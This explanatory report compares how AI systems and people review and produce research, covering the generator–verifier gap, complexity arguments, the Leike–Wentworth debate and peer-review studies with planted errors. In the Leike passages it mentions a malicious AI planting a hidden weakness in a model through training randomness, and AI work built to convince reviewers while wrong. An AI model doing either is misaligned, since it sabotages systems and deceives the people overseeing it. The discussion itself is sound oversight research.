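# Reviewing and Producing Research: How the Two Abilities Relate and How Each Is Measured in AI Systems

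## What producing and reviewing research involve, and how ability is scored

Producing research means choosing a question, designing and running work that could answer it, and drawing a conclusion. Reviewing research means finding errors in a piece of work, judging its worth, and deciding what to believe. Most scientists write papers and also assess other people's papers before publication at the request of journals and conferences, which is called peer review.

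Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now plan experiments, write the code and draft the paper. They can also criticise and score papers. Skill at producing research does not guarantee skill at reviewing it, or the reverse. A critic may spot a flaw in a paper they could never have written, and a capable experimenter may miss a hole in a finished argument. Researchers call the difference between how well a system judges work and how well it produces it the generator–verifier gap. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI research tools up to June 2026, conclude that AI systems produce plausible research faster than they can show it to be correct.

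### One small study, from question to paper

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo, 2025) shows what the work involves. Dang and Ngo set out to make a small language model better at mathematics for about $42 of computing.

Dang and Ngo began by choosing a question. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve the reasoning of a model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They asked whether the same approach would work on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using four graphics processors for at most 24 hours. This is a sensible question for a small team because a day of computing can answer it, and people without large budgets would want to know the answer.

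Dang and Ngo then designed the experiment, choosing a starting model, training problems, a reward and a definition of success. They cut a public collection of 59,029 questions to 18,615, keeping mathematics problems with a clearly marked final answer and dropping those that were too easy or badly formed. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a further reward for formatting its answer properly. Success meant solving a higher share of problems at the first attempt on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The two relevant here are AIME24, with 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and AMC23, with 40.

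Execution ran into problems. In the first run, the model's AMC23 score rose from 63% to 70% within 100 training steps. After 200 steps it fell below 60%, and the model started to produce unreadable text and languages other than English. Dang and Ngo suspected that the problems were too hard for the answer length they allowed, so they mixed in easier ones. In the second run, the score reached 80% before it also fell. For the third run, they changed the reward to favour short correct answers, which steadied answer length, but the AMC23 score reached only 72.5%.

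Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight AI researchers, who described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Coding and debugging seemed to take them far more time than coming up with hypotheses.

Interpretation means drawing a claim from the numbers. Dang and Ngo kept one version of the model from each run, saved at step 50 or 100, before the decline. They concluded that reinforcement learning can cheaply improve a small model's reasoning, at least early in training. Their main results were the rise from 63% to 80% on AMC23 and a score of 46.7% on AIME24, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview, a much more expensive OpenAI model.

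Finally they wrote the paper and released their code and data. Kong and colleagues count writing as a separate phase of research because it organises evidence into an argument. It comes after "creation", which covers everything from the idea to the figures, and before "validation", which covers peer review and the authors' response. The last phase, "dissemination", includes talks and posters.

### The same paper in a reviewer's hands

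A reviewer who picks up this paper has several separate jobs.

One part of reviewing is finding errors and weak spots. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. The rise from 63% to 80% on AMC23 is about seven problems. A careful reader of the results table would also notice that the headline AMC23 and AIME24 scores come from different versions of the model. The version that scored 80% on AMC23 scored 30.0% on AIME24, barely above the starting model's 28.8%. Dang and Ngo disclose this, but their opening summary puts the two headline scores side by side.

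A closely related task is checking that the evidence supports the claims. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tells its 2026 reviewers to ask whether the experiments test the hypotheses and whether the claims follow from the results. It warns that this often takes the most time. Here the reviewer would want to know whether the gains are larger than chance could produce.

ICML asks reviewers to rate a paper's originality and significance separately from its soundness, since a paper can be strong on one and weak on the others. Dang and Ngo adapted an existing training algorithm, so most of what is new in their paper is the tiny budget and the account of what went wrong. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about how valuable that is.

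The reviewer then recommends a decision and states a level of confidence. At ICML, the recommendation is on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and confidence is rated from 1 to 5. Reviewers also suggest fixes. An obvious one here is to repeat the tests many times and report how much the scores vary.

Expectations of reviewers go well beyond this list. Glonti, Cauchi and colleagues (2019), in *A scoping review on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers*, collected 73 tasks from 222 articles and other documents about biomedical journals. The most common was checking that the data support the interpretation. They also note that reviewers only advise the editor, who decides whether to publish. They object to the common assumption among journals that experience as an author gives someone the skills to review. They raise this as a concern without testing whether the assumption holds,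 which is this report's central question applied to people.

### Where the jobs overlap

Producing research involves constantly reviewing one's own work. Dang and Ngo examined their first run critically, formed a view of why it failed, and designed their second run in response. In the newsletter essay *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) counts sanity-checking the results as a basic part of doing science, alongside picking a direction and running the experiments. A research system that could not criticise its own work would carry its early mistakes into the final paper.

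Reviewing research sometimes requires producing it too, because reading is not always enough. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested Dang and Ngo's three Open-RS models, along with many others. They used one standard set-up and ran each of the two competition benchmarks ten times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so changing it changes which answers the model gives. The table gives the percentage of problems solved; the figure after ± is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ten runs differed.

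| Model | AIME24, Dang and Ngo | AIME24, re-test | AMC23, Dang and Ngo | AMC23, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.8 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 62.9 | 71.5 ± 3.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 30.0 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 ± 3.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 30.0 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 80.0 | 73.0 ± 5.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 72.5 | 69.2 ± 5.5 |

In the re-test, the AIME24 score fell from 46.7% to about 30%. On AMC23, much of the apparent gain vanished because the starting model did better than it had in the original comparison. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement over the starting model, so random variation could account for the differences. DeepScaleR, another model developed from the same starting point, kept a clear advantage when tested by the same method.

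Nobody could have established this from the paper's text alone. A sharp reader could have suspected it, given 30 problems and no error bars, but settling it meant designing, running and interpreting new experiments, so the reviewing had become research. Ordinary peer review rarely goes that far. The AI conference NeurIPS does not expect its 2026 reviewers to verify every line of a proof, even though the evidence in a theoretical paper is all on the page.

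### Research agents and AI reviewers

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up research with tools such as code and web search. It consists of a language model and a program, often called a scaffold, that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results to the model. This cycle repeats until the work is done or the budget runs out.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) built an agent using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it its own virtual computer, open web access, graphics processors for experiments, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and six days to work. The agent could delegate parts of the work to copies of itself and keep a research log.

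An AI reviewer is an AI system that criticises, scores or ranks research. It can be as simple as a language model given a paper and a review form. The agent in this experiment had a helper of this kind, which saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside reviewing services. The same underlying model can act as a research agent or an AI reviewer, depending on its instructions, tools and the material it is given. A test result for one role does not automatically carry over to the other.

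### How to read the scores

Most tests of either ability end in one of a handful of statistics.

Accuracy is the share of judgements that are correct. It means little without its chance level, the score that guessing would earn. Guessing gives 50% when an AI system has to say which of two papers is better, and 25% when there are four options. Accuracy is even more misleading when the data are lopsided. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, a program that rejects every paper will be right 75% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the separate success rates for accepted and rejected papers. The program that rejects everything gets 0% on accepted papers and 100% on rejected ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

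Precision and recall suit the hunt for errors. Imagine a set of papers with 20 known errors. An AI reviewer makes 30 complaints, and 12 of them each identify a different real error. Its precision, the share of complaints that are right, is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Its recall, the share of errors that it found, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. An AI reviewer can push up recall by complaining about everything, and can push up precision by reporting only the most blatant mistake. The F1 score combines the two figures in a way that rewards neither trick:

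$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the example it comes to 0.48. Precision also depends on how common errors are in the papers under test, so figures from different tests are hard to compare.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no such relation. An AI reviewer that scores every paper exactly two points higher than a human does has a correlation of 1 with that human. A high correlation therefore shows that a reviewer ranks papers much as people do, but not whether its scores are too high.

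For decisions such as accept or reject, the simplest measure of agreement between raters is how often they coincide. Some of that is luck. The kappa coefficient subtracts it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement the raters reached and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Kappa depends on how chance is defined, and *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a statistical guide, describes several definitions in common use. Suppose two reviewers each accept a quarter of papers and agree on 75% of all papers. If chance means that each tosses a fair coin, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.5. If it means that each accepts a quarter of papers at random, $p_e$ is 0.625 and kappa drops to 0.33. No measure of agreement shows that the raters are right, since an AI reviewer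 can agree with humans who are mistaken.

A single score for "research ability" would hide most of what people want to know. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two projects without human help, including hundreds of experiments, but experts rejected both papers. One of the papers received 3 out of 4 for originality and 1 out of 4 for clarity. An overall mark of "reject" doesn't show that the engineering was competent, while a test of engineering alone would have missed the poor choices that led experts to reject the papers. Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI reviewer also wants to know how many serious errors it misses.

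One remedy is to break the job into tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. With such a list, a reader who sees a benchmark score rise can ask which parts of the job the benchmark covers. The ratings are subjective estimates by the people who drew up the list, who invite corrections.

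## Theoretical arguments on whether checking is easier than producing

Many people who work on AI expect reviewing research to be easier than producing it. Their usual reason comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation it takes to solve a problem.

### P, NP and the factors of 8051

Suppose someone wants the prime factors of 8051. The simplest method is to divide by each prime in turn. The first 22 primes, from 2 to 79, all leave a remainder, but the 23rd, 83, divides 8051 exactly and gives 97. Anyone who has the answer can confirm it with one multiplication, 83 × 97.

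The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by the school method takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications. Recovering the primes from their product by trial division would take more than $10^{96}$ divisions. Much faster methods exist, and complexity theorists want to know how fast a method could be.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 85?" is a question of this kind, and 83 is the certificate. In symbols, a problem $L$ is in NP if there are a polynomial $p$ and a polynomial-time checking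 program $V$ such that

$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x, w) = 1$$

where $x$ is the input, $w$ is the certificate and the bars denote length.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem from scratch. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is an open question. Sometimes a shortcut replaces the search. For example, someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can immediately factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). If P = NP, every problem in NP can be solved efficiently. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*.

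A proof that P ≠ NP would not establish how much harder it is to find solutions than to check them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption, held that satisfying a set of logical conditions, a standard NP problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in autumn 2026, a result that Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*. Finding solutions therefore takes less time than many theorists had assumed, though it may still take far longer than checking them.

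P versus NP is a formal conjecture, but the name also stands for a looser idea. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2026) describes this idea as the notion that people can efficiently compute whatever they can efficiently verify. Arguments about research nearly always rest on the loose version. Mathematics has good examples. Mathematicians had tried for decades to prove that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical exception to the expected pattern of prime numbers, do not exist. An OpenAI model proved it in October 2026. The proof was eight pages long, the mathematician Ben Green cut it to five, and an expert can check it in a few hours, according to *OpenAI Cracks a Century-Old Mystery in Number Theory*, from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026).

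### A program that halts

NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show only that some of these problems are hard to solve. It would not show that checking is easier than producing in general. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, made this point in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) and gave an example in which checking is harder than producing.

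A program halts if it eventually stops. It is easy to write one that halts, such as a single line that prints "hello", but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Suppose a program H could always decide correctly. Then one could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts that D halts and stopping if H predicts that D loops forever. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

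Commenters on Wentworth's post objected that the example compares two different tasks, because the producer has to make only one program with the property and can choose an easy one, while the checker has to handle every program anyone could write. One commenter gave the example of a pile of sand. Making a pile more than six inches tall is easy, since the builder can aim for twelve, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments and a definition of "tall". However, a customer can reject a borderline pile and ask for a taller one, and an employer can send back a program if it is unclear whether it halts.

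Another commenter pointed out that for a fixed yes-or-no question, checking never has to take more work than solving, because the checker can always solve the question again. Research reviewers can do something similar, as when Hochlehnert and colleagues settled the doubts about Dang and Ngo's small models by rerunning the tests. This limits how much work reviewing can require, but a reviewer who has to redo the study saves no work.

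The number 8051 can also illustrate Wentworth's side. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 knows that the result has exactly two prime factors, but someone given only 8051 must find the factors to confirm this. If the producer includes the factors, checking becomes easy. How hard work is to check therefore depends partly on what comes with it, which for research would include code, data and records of failed runs.

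### Leike's argument from everyday cases

Jan Leike worked at OpenAI on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research, with people judging the results. The plan works only if judging is easier than doing. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), he argued that this holds very widely.

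Leike's evidence that checking is easier than producing consists of the belief that P ≠ NP and examples from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match that they could never play in. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies judge employees in far less time than the employees spend working. Leike also mentions an exception, the market for nutritional supplements, where buyers would need a laboratory to check the contents and low-quality products are common.

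His argument about research relies on an experiment at NeurIPS in which separate committees judged the same papers. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. The committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of decisions about which papers deserved a prominent presentation slot. He considers this a lot of signal for so little effort.

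Neither figure corrects for chance agreement, so both are weaker evidence than they appear. As in the earlier kappa example, two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Chance agreement is even higher for prominent slots because they are rare. Two committees that each picked 3% of papers at random would agree on 94% of papers. The 77% suggests that reviewers respond to something real in the papers, but it doesn't show that they can find the errors.

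Leike named several exceptions to his claim that checking is easier than producing. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but recognising that a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Work designed to deceive is another exception. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. Leike was unsure about code that is too risky to run, because rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a concealed flaw.

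He also argued that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, a human who solves the problem cannot convince anyone else, so every developer has to solve it again.

### Objections and replies

Much of the dispute took place in the comments on Wentworth's post and on an earlier essay by Leike, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022).

Checking can be harder than producing because a producer can choose familiar methods, while a checker has to evaluate whatever methods the producer chose. Programmers often find it easier to write code than to validate a stranger's code for this reason. The standard reply is that a good reviewer rejects whatever is too hard to follow. Websites do something similar when they stop visitors from posting raw HTML, which is hard to check for harmful content, and accept only a simpler format. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared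 To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) distinguished outputs that leave a reviewer unsure from outputs that leave a reviewer confident and wrong. Rejection helps only with the first kind, because the reviewer has to notice the difficulty.

Rejecting work that reviewers cannot verify keeps out deceptive work, but it also discards correct work that nobody can justify, so reviewers lose some of what the model can do. Leike considers a model that writes code relying on a certain number being prime. The model has a reliable sense that the number is prime but can give no evidence, so Leike would throw the code away.

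A more basic objection is that checking research can be easier than producing it and still be too hard. Wentworth's critics and supporters argued about this in the case of peer review. On one view, reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers need not catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write a paper either if including an error carried the same penalty, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. Both points can be true, and which one matters depends on how much harm a single missed flaw would do. A missed flaw wastes some time in an ordinary paper, but could do far more harm in research on controlling advanced AI.

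In the 2024 essay, Wentworth argued that most of the goods in his house have faults that he did not notice when he bought them and that would have been worth paying to remove. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see. He expects AI systems that do research for people to produce similar faults. The example supports the claim that checking is hard, but it is weak evidence against Leike's claim that checking is easier than producing, because building a better refrigerator would not have been easier for Wentworth than researching the one he bought.

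The sharpest disagreement was about persuasion. If people select research by how good it looks, they will also select work that fools them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one participant illustrated this concern with invented numbers. If $2^{200}$ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer and only $2^{100}$ of them are correct, a promising proposal picked at random has a one in $2^{100}$ chance of being correct, and selecting further for promising looks does not improve the odds. More time to study the proposals would reduce the number that look convincing, perhaps from $2^{250}$ after a day to $2^{150}$ after five years, but almost all of those remaining would still be wrong.

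Another participant replied that, by the same count, almost all of human researchers' proposals would also be persuasive and wrong. Human researchers do better than that because they are mostly trying to get it right rather than picking at random from everything that sounds good, and their readers rely on them to do so. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) makes this reliance explicit by distinguishing between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it. A detailed, consistent alibi is good evidence when the suspect would struggle to invent one, as an ordinary person would, but not when the suspect is superintelligent. The counting argument is therefore strong to the extent that training rewards an AI system for convincing reviewers and nobody has independent evidence of how the system reached its conclusions.

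Leike had said that if evaluation were hard, good proposals would fail to convince. A participant in the same discussion worried instead that bad proposals would convince too easily, and cited the history of philosophy and cryptography. He guessed that inventing AES, a widely used cipher, took about a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, and noted that nobody can yet prove AES secure. His opponent still thought that recognising a good cipher, or a good attack on one, was plainly easier than inventing it. They disagreed partly because they were counting different work. Most of the effort of evaluation went into learning which attacks to look for, and now that the field knows this, judging another cipher takes little effort.

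Leike's main answer to these problems is to give the checker help. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) observed that people are bad at finding bugs in code but much better at confirming a bug that someone has pointed out. A second AI system could point out the bugs. Leike reports that in early work on this idea, people who saw criticisms written by a model found 50% more flaws in short summaries than people working alone.

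Complexity theory explains both the appeal and the limit of this proposal. The claim that a flaw exists has an easily checked proof (a "certificate"), which is the flaw itself, but the claim that no flaw exists usually has no such proof. One commenter on Wentworth's post noted that an AI system could keep reporting problems for people to fix without ever giving them reason to believe that none remained, so they would have to trust it when it reported none. Leike concedes that knowing when to trust the assistant is a core open problem, since the assistant will have to do tasks that people cannot check directly.

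Participants in the same thread also disagreed about whether flaws can stay hard to see after someone has pointed them out. One argued that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they don't exist, and suggested looking for them in a contest for obfuscated C code. Another replied that in a contest for C programs that look innocent but misbehave, laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they had an explanation. An attacker can prove that a software flaw is real by breaking into the system, but many research claims have no such decisive test.

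### Learning to verify without learning to generate

The arguments so far mix two kinds of gap. The first is a property of a task, and compares the least work any method needs to find an answer with the least work needed to check one. P versus NP concerns this kind. The second, the generator–verifier gap, is a property of a particular system on a particular task.

Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct answers to a question $x$. Write $G$ for the probability that the system produces an answer in $C(x)$, averaged over the questions. Write $V$ for the probability that it prefers the correct answer when it sees one correct and one incorrect answer, counting ties as half. A system that guesses has a $V$ of 0.5, so a fair comparison first rescales $V$ to run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement:

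$$\text{gap} = (2V - 1) - G$$

A positive gap means the system judges answers better than it produces them. The size of the gap depends on which wrong answers the test includes, because absurd ones are easy to reject.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that such a gap can be enormous. They studied reward models, which score answers and which developers use to train language models. One type, the implicit reward model, takes its score from the language model's own probabilities:

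$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model produces answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Raising an answer's score means making the model more likely to produce it. It therefore seemed that a model of this type could learn to judge only by learning to produce.

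Razin and colleagues call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. They call a language model an efficient generator if its chance of a correct answer shrinks no faster than polynomially as questions get longer, so that a reasonable number of attempts will usually yield one. Their theorem is that an implicit reward model can be a verifier with margin $\delta$ even if

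$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

for every question. The chance of producing a correct answer need rise by no more than a fixed factor.

One can see why by multiplying the original model's probability of each correct answer by 10, leaving the incorrect ones alone, and rescaling so that the total is 1. The new model scores every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by exactly $\beta \ln 10$, so it judges perfectly. But if the original model had one chance in a trillion of answering correctly, the new one has only about one in 100 billion, so it is still useless for producing answers.

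The theorem assumes that every answer is either correct or incorrect, which is true of arithmetic but rarely of research plans. It proves that a suitable set of probabilities exists, but not that training will find it. The construction also depends on information about which answers are correct, and no practical model could encode that information for a task that is hard to check. The theorem shows that judging answers does not require the ability to produce them, but it does not make judging easier.

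Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit each point exactly once. Checking a proposed route means following it and confirming that each step uses an existing link, while finding one is among the hardest problems in NP. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on networks paired with one valid route and one invalid route. On networks it had not seen, the implicit reward model scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a reward model with a separate scoring component. When asked to produce routes, it produced no valid ones, even for the networks in its training set. By the formula above, its gap is 0.986 out of a possible 1.

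This is strong evidence that the two abilities can differ in a trained model, at least on a task chosen for its large gap between checking and producing and its exact definition of success. Elsewhere in the paper, paraphrasing or translating the answers often made implicit reward models less accurate because the models relied heavily on particular words, so a model can score well as a judge while still reacting partly to the wording.

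### What the arguments predict for research tasks

Research contains tasks at very different distances from the Hamiltonian cycle.

| Task | P ≠ NP | Leike's argument | Wentworth's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Applies: a short proof is a certificate | Checking is much easier | The formal statement may not be the intended one |
| Code with tests | Applies to whatever the tests cover | Checking is easier, above all if the code is safe to run | Flaws outside the tests stay hidden |
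| Empirical claim | Does not apply: a paper is not a full certificate | Checking is easier, though noisy | The paper holds too little information |
| Choice of direction | Does not apply | Probably easier, but hard to measure | The checker may not know what to look for |

In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *After the Riemann Hypothesis, the Algebraic Version of P ≠ NP Is Proved* (Ifeng 凤凰网, 2026) explains that Lean confirms each step follows but cannot confirm that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper, so people have to compare the definitions and assumptions. Comparing them is much less work than finding the proof.

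Software tests leave more to human judgement. Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor who returns a large block of C code. Tools can prove that code meets a specification, but he expects writing down exactly what he wants to take as much work as writing the code.

He also describes reading a paper that claims a role for the FoxO proteins in inflammation during skull surgery. He could look for suspicious statistics or badly faked data, but could not reliably tell from the paper alone whether the result was right. Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical science, because new experiments keep testing old claims and experts have often reached agreement. The two views are compatible if a whole field can judge a result much better over years than one reader can in an afternoon.

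Choosing a direction depends on research judgement, the ability to tell which questions and plans are worth pursuing before there is a certificate or experimental result to check them against. Carlsmith has a similar worry about conceptual work, such as philosophy and forecasting, where people must rely mainly on thinking it over and have a poor record of agreeing. Leike, now at Anthropic, has become more cautious about this problem. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he reports little progress in supervising AI on hard tasks with fuzzy criteria, despite much of a year's work, and accepts that research taste could become a bottleneck. He suggests letting AI systems try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones. This replaces judgement beforehand with checking afterwards, but it requires running many experiments that lead nowhere.

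Theory cannot establish how often a given reviewer misses a serious error, which is the number Leike and Wentworth most need. P ≠ NP concerns the best possible method on the hardest cases of a problem as it grows without limit, whereas a reviewer is a particular person or model with one paper and a few hours. Theory can show that a model could judge well what it cannot produce, but measuring how often this happens requires experiments in which the same model both solves problems and judges solutions.

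## What studies of human reviewers show

Scientists have long both done research and reviewed it, so studies of people can help show whether good researchers also make good reviewers. An ideal study would separately measure how well a large group of scientists do research and how well they review, then compare the two. Studies of journal reviewers have graded the reviews directly but used career facts such as rank, publications and grants as a stand-in for research ability.

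### Which researchers write good reviews

Editors at the medical journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rate every review from 1 to 5. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, used these ratings to look for what good reviewers have in common. They surveyed 306 reviewers about their careers and matched the answers to the ratings of 2,856 reviews they had written over four years. They compared acceptable reviews (3 or higher) with unacceptable ones, and excellent reviews (4 or 5) with those that scored 3.

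Most signs of a successful research career did not predict how well someone reviewed. Academic rank made no significant difference, and neither did having led a grant-funded project. Formal training in critical appraisal, the skill of judging medical studies, did not help either. Two kinds of experience in judging research were associated with better reviews. Editorial board members were more likely to write excellent reviews, and people who had assessed grant applications were more likely to write acceptable ones. However, members of research ethics boards wrote worse reviews, and Callaham and Tercier could not explain why.

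Reviewers at university hospitals did better in both comparisons, with an odds ratio of 1.42 for excellent reviews. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. If 70% of other reviewers' acceptable reviews were excellent, about 77% of university hospital reviewers' acceptable reviews would be.

Together, these facts were almost useless for picking reviewers. Given one better and one worse review, a statistical model that used everything in the survey would rank the better one higher only 52% or 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

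The study's sample weakens this evidence that the skills are separate. The journal stops using reviewers who regularly score 1 or 2, so only 7% of the reviews were unsatisfactory, and such a narrow range of quality makes any link with career success harder to detect. Most of the reviewers were also associate or full professors. The study suggests that more career success does not lead to better reviewing among established academics, but it cannot show whether someone who has never done research could review well.

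Callaham and Tercier found four earlier studies, with broadly similar results. Black and colleagues (1998) examined reviews of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Reviewers under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but age and training explained only 2% of the variation in quality. Publication experience and current research activity were not associated with review quality. Evans and colleagues (1993) found no advantage for prolific authors among 201 reviewers, and Stossel (1985) found that high-status reviewers wrote the lowest-quality reviews and refused the most requests to review.

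Evans and colleagues did find that one combination of features had a large effect. A reviewer who was under 40, at a top institution, known personally to the editor and unaware of the authors' names had an 87% chance of writing a good review, compared with 7% for a reviewer with none of these features. Only 4% of reviewers had all four. Knowing the editor may also make reviewers try harder without making them more skilled.

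The advantage of youth is similarly hard to interpret. The summary of Callaham and Tercier's paper lists relative youth as a significant predictor, but the results that control for other factors do not. Callaham and Tercier suggest that younger reviewers may be more motivated and have fewer competing duties. *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard*, an overview for authors and reviewers, describes a 14-year study in which most reviewers' scores fell over time. The proposed reasons were cognitive change, competing priorities and rising expectations, and only the first concerns ability. Time spent on reviews does not seem to explain the advantage by itself, because the hours that reviewers reported spending did not predict quality in Black's study.

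These findings depend on whether editors' ratings measure reviewing skill. Callaham, Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability of Editors' Subjective Quality Ratings of Peer Reviews of Manuscripts*, tested this by sending 124 reviewers a fictitious manuscript containing flaws. Reviewers' average ratings correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones. So reviewers do differ in skill, even though their CVs barely predict it. How often a reviewer's recommendation matched the editor's decision predicted neither the ratings nor the ability to find flaws well.

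### Papers with planted errors

The fictitious manuscript was a known-error test, which has reviewers assess papers whose errors were planted or already known. Researchers now test AI reviewers the same way. Because they have a list of the errors, they can measure a reviewer's recall, the share of those errors the reviewer finds.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *The effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 replied. On average, these reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports did not significantly change this number. Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*, adds that a few reviewers noticed four or five weaknesses and quite a lot noticed none.

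A larger experiment at the *BMJ* also tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomised trials (which assign people or groups to treatments by chance) and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They split about 600 reviewers into three groups. One attended a day-long workshop, another received a self-study package, and the third received no training. They asked everyone to review the first paper before the training and the other two afterwards. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later reported the averages for all the reviewers together.

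| Test paper | Errors counted | Average found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

Training helped reviewers slightly, but the benefit faded. On the second paper, the self-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third paper, about six months later, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for earlier performance. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. These courses were short, so years of training in research methods might help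 more, as Black's result for epidemiology and statistics suggests.

A checklist may help reviewers more than a course does. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test in which trained junior researchers used an online tool to check reports of randomised trials. They detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. This is some evidence that people can do part of a reviewer's job well without a long research career. But the tool listed what to look for, and checking that a paper reports its methods fully is easier than checking that the methods are sound.

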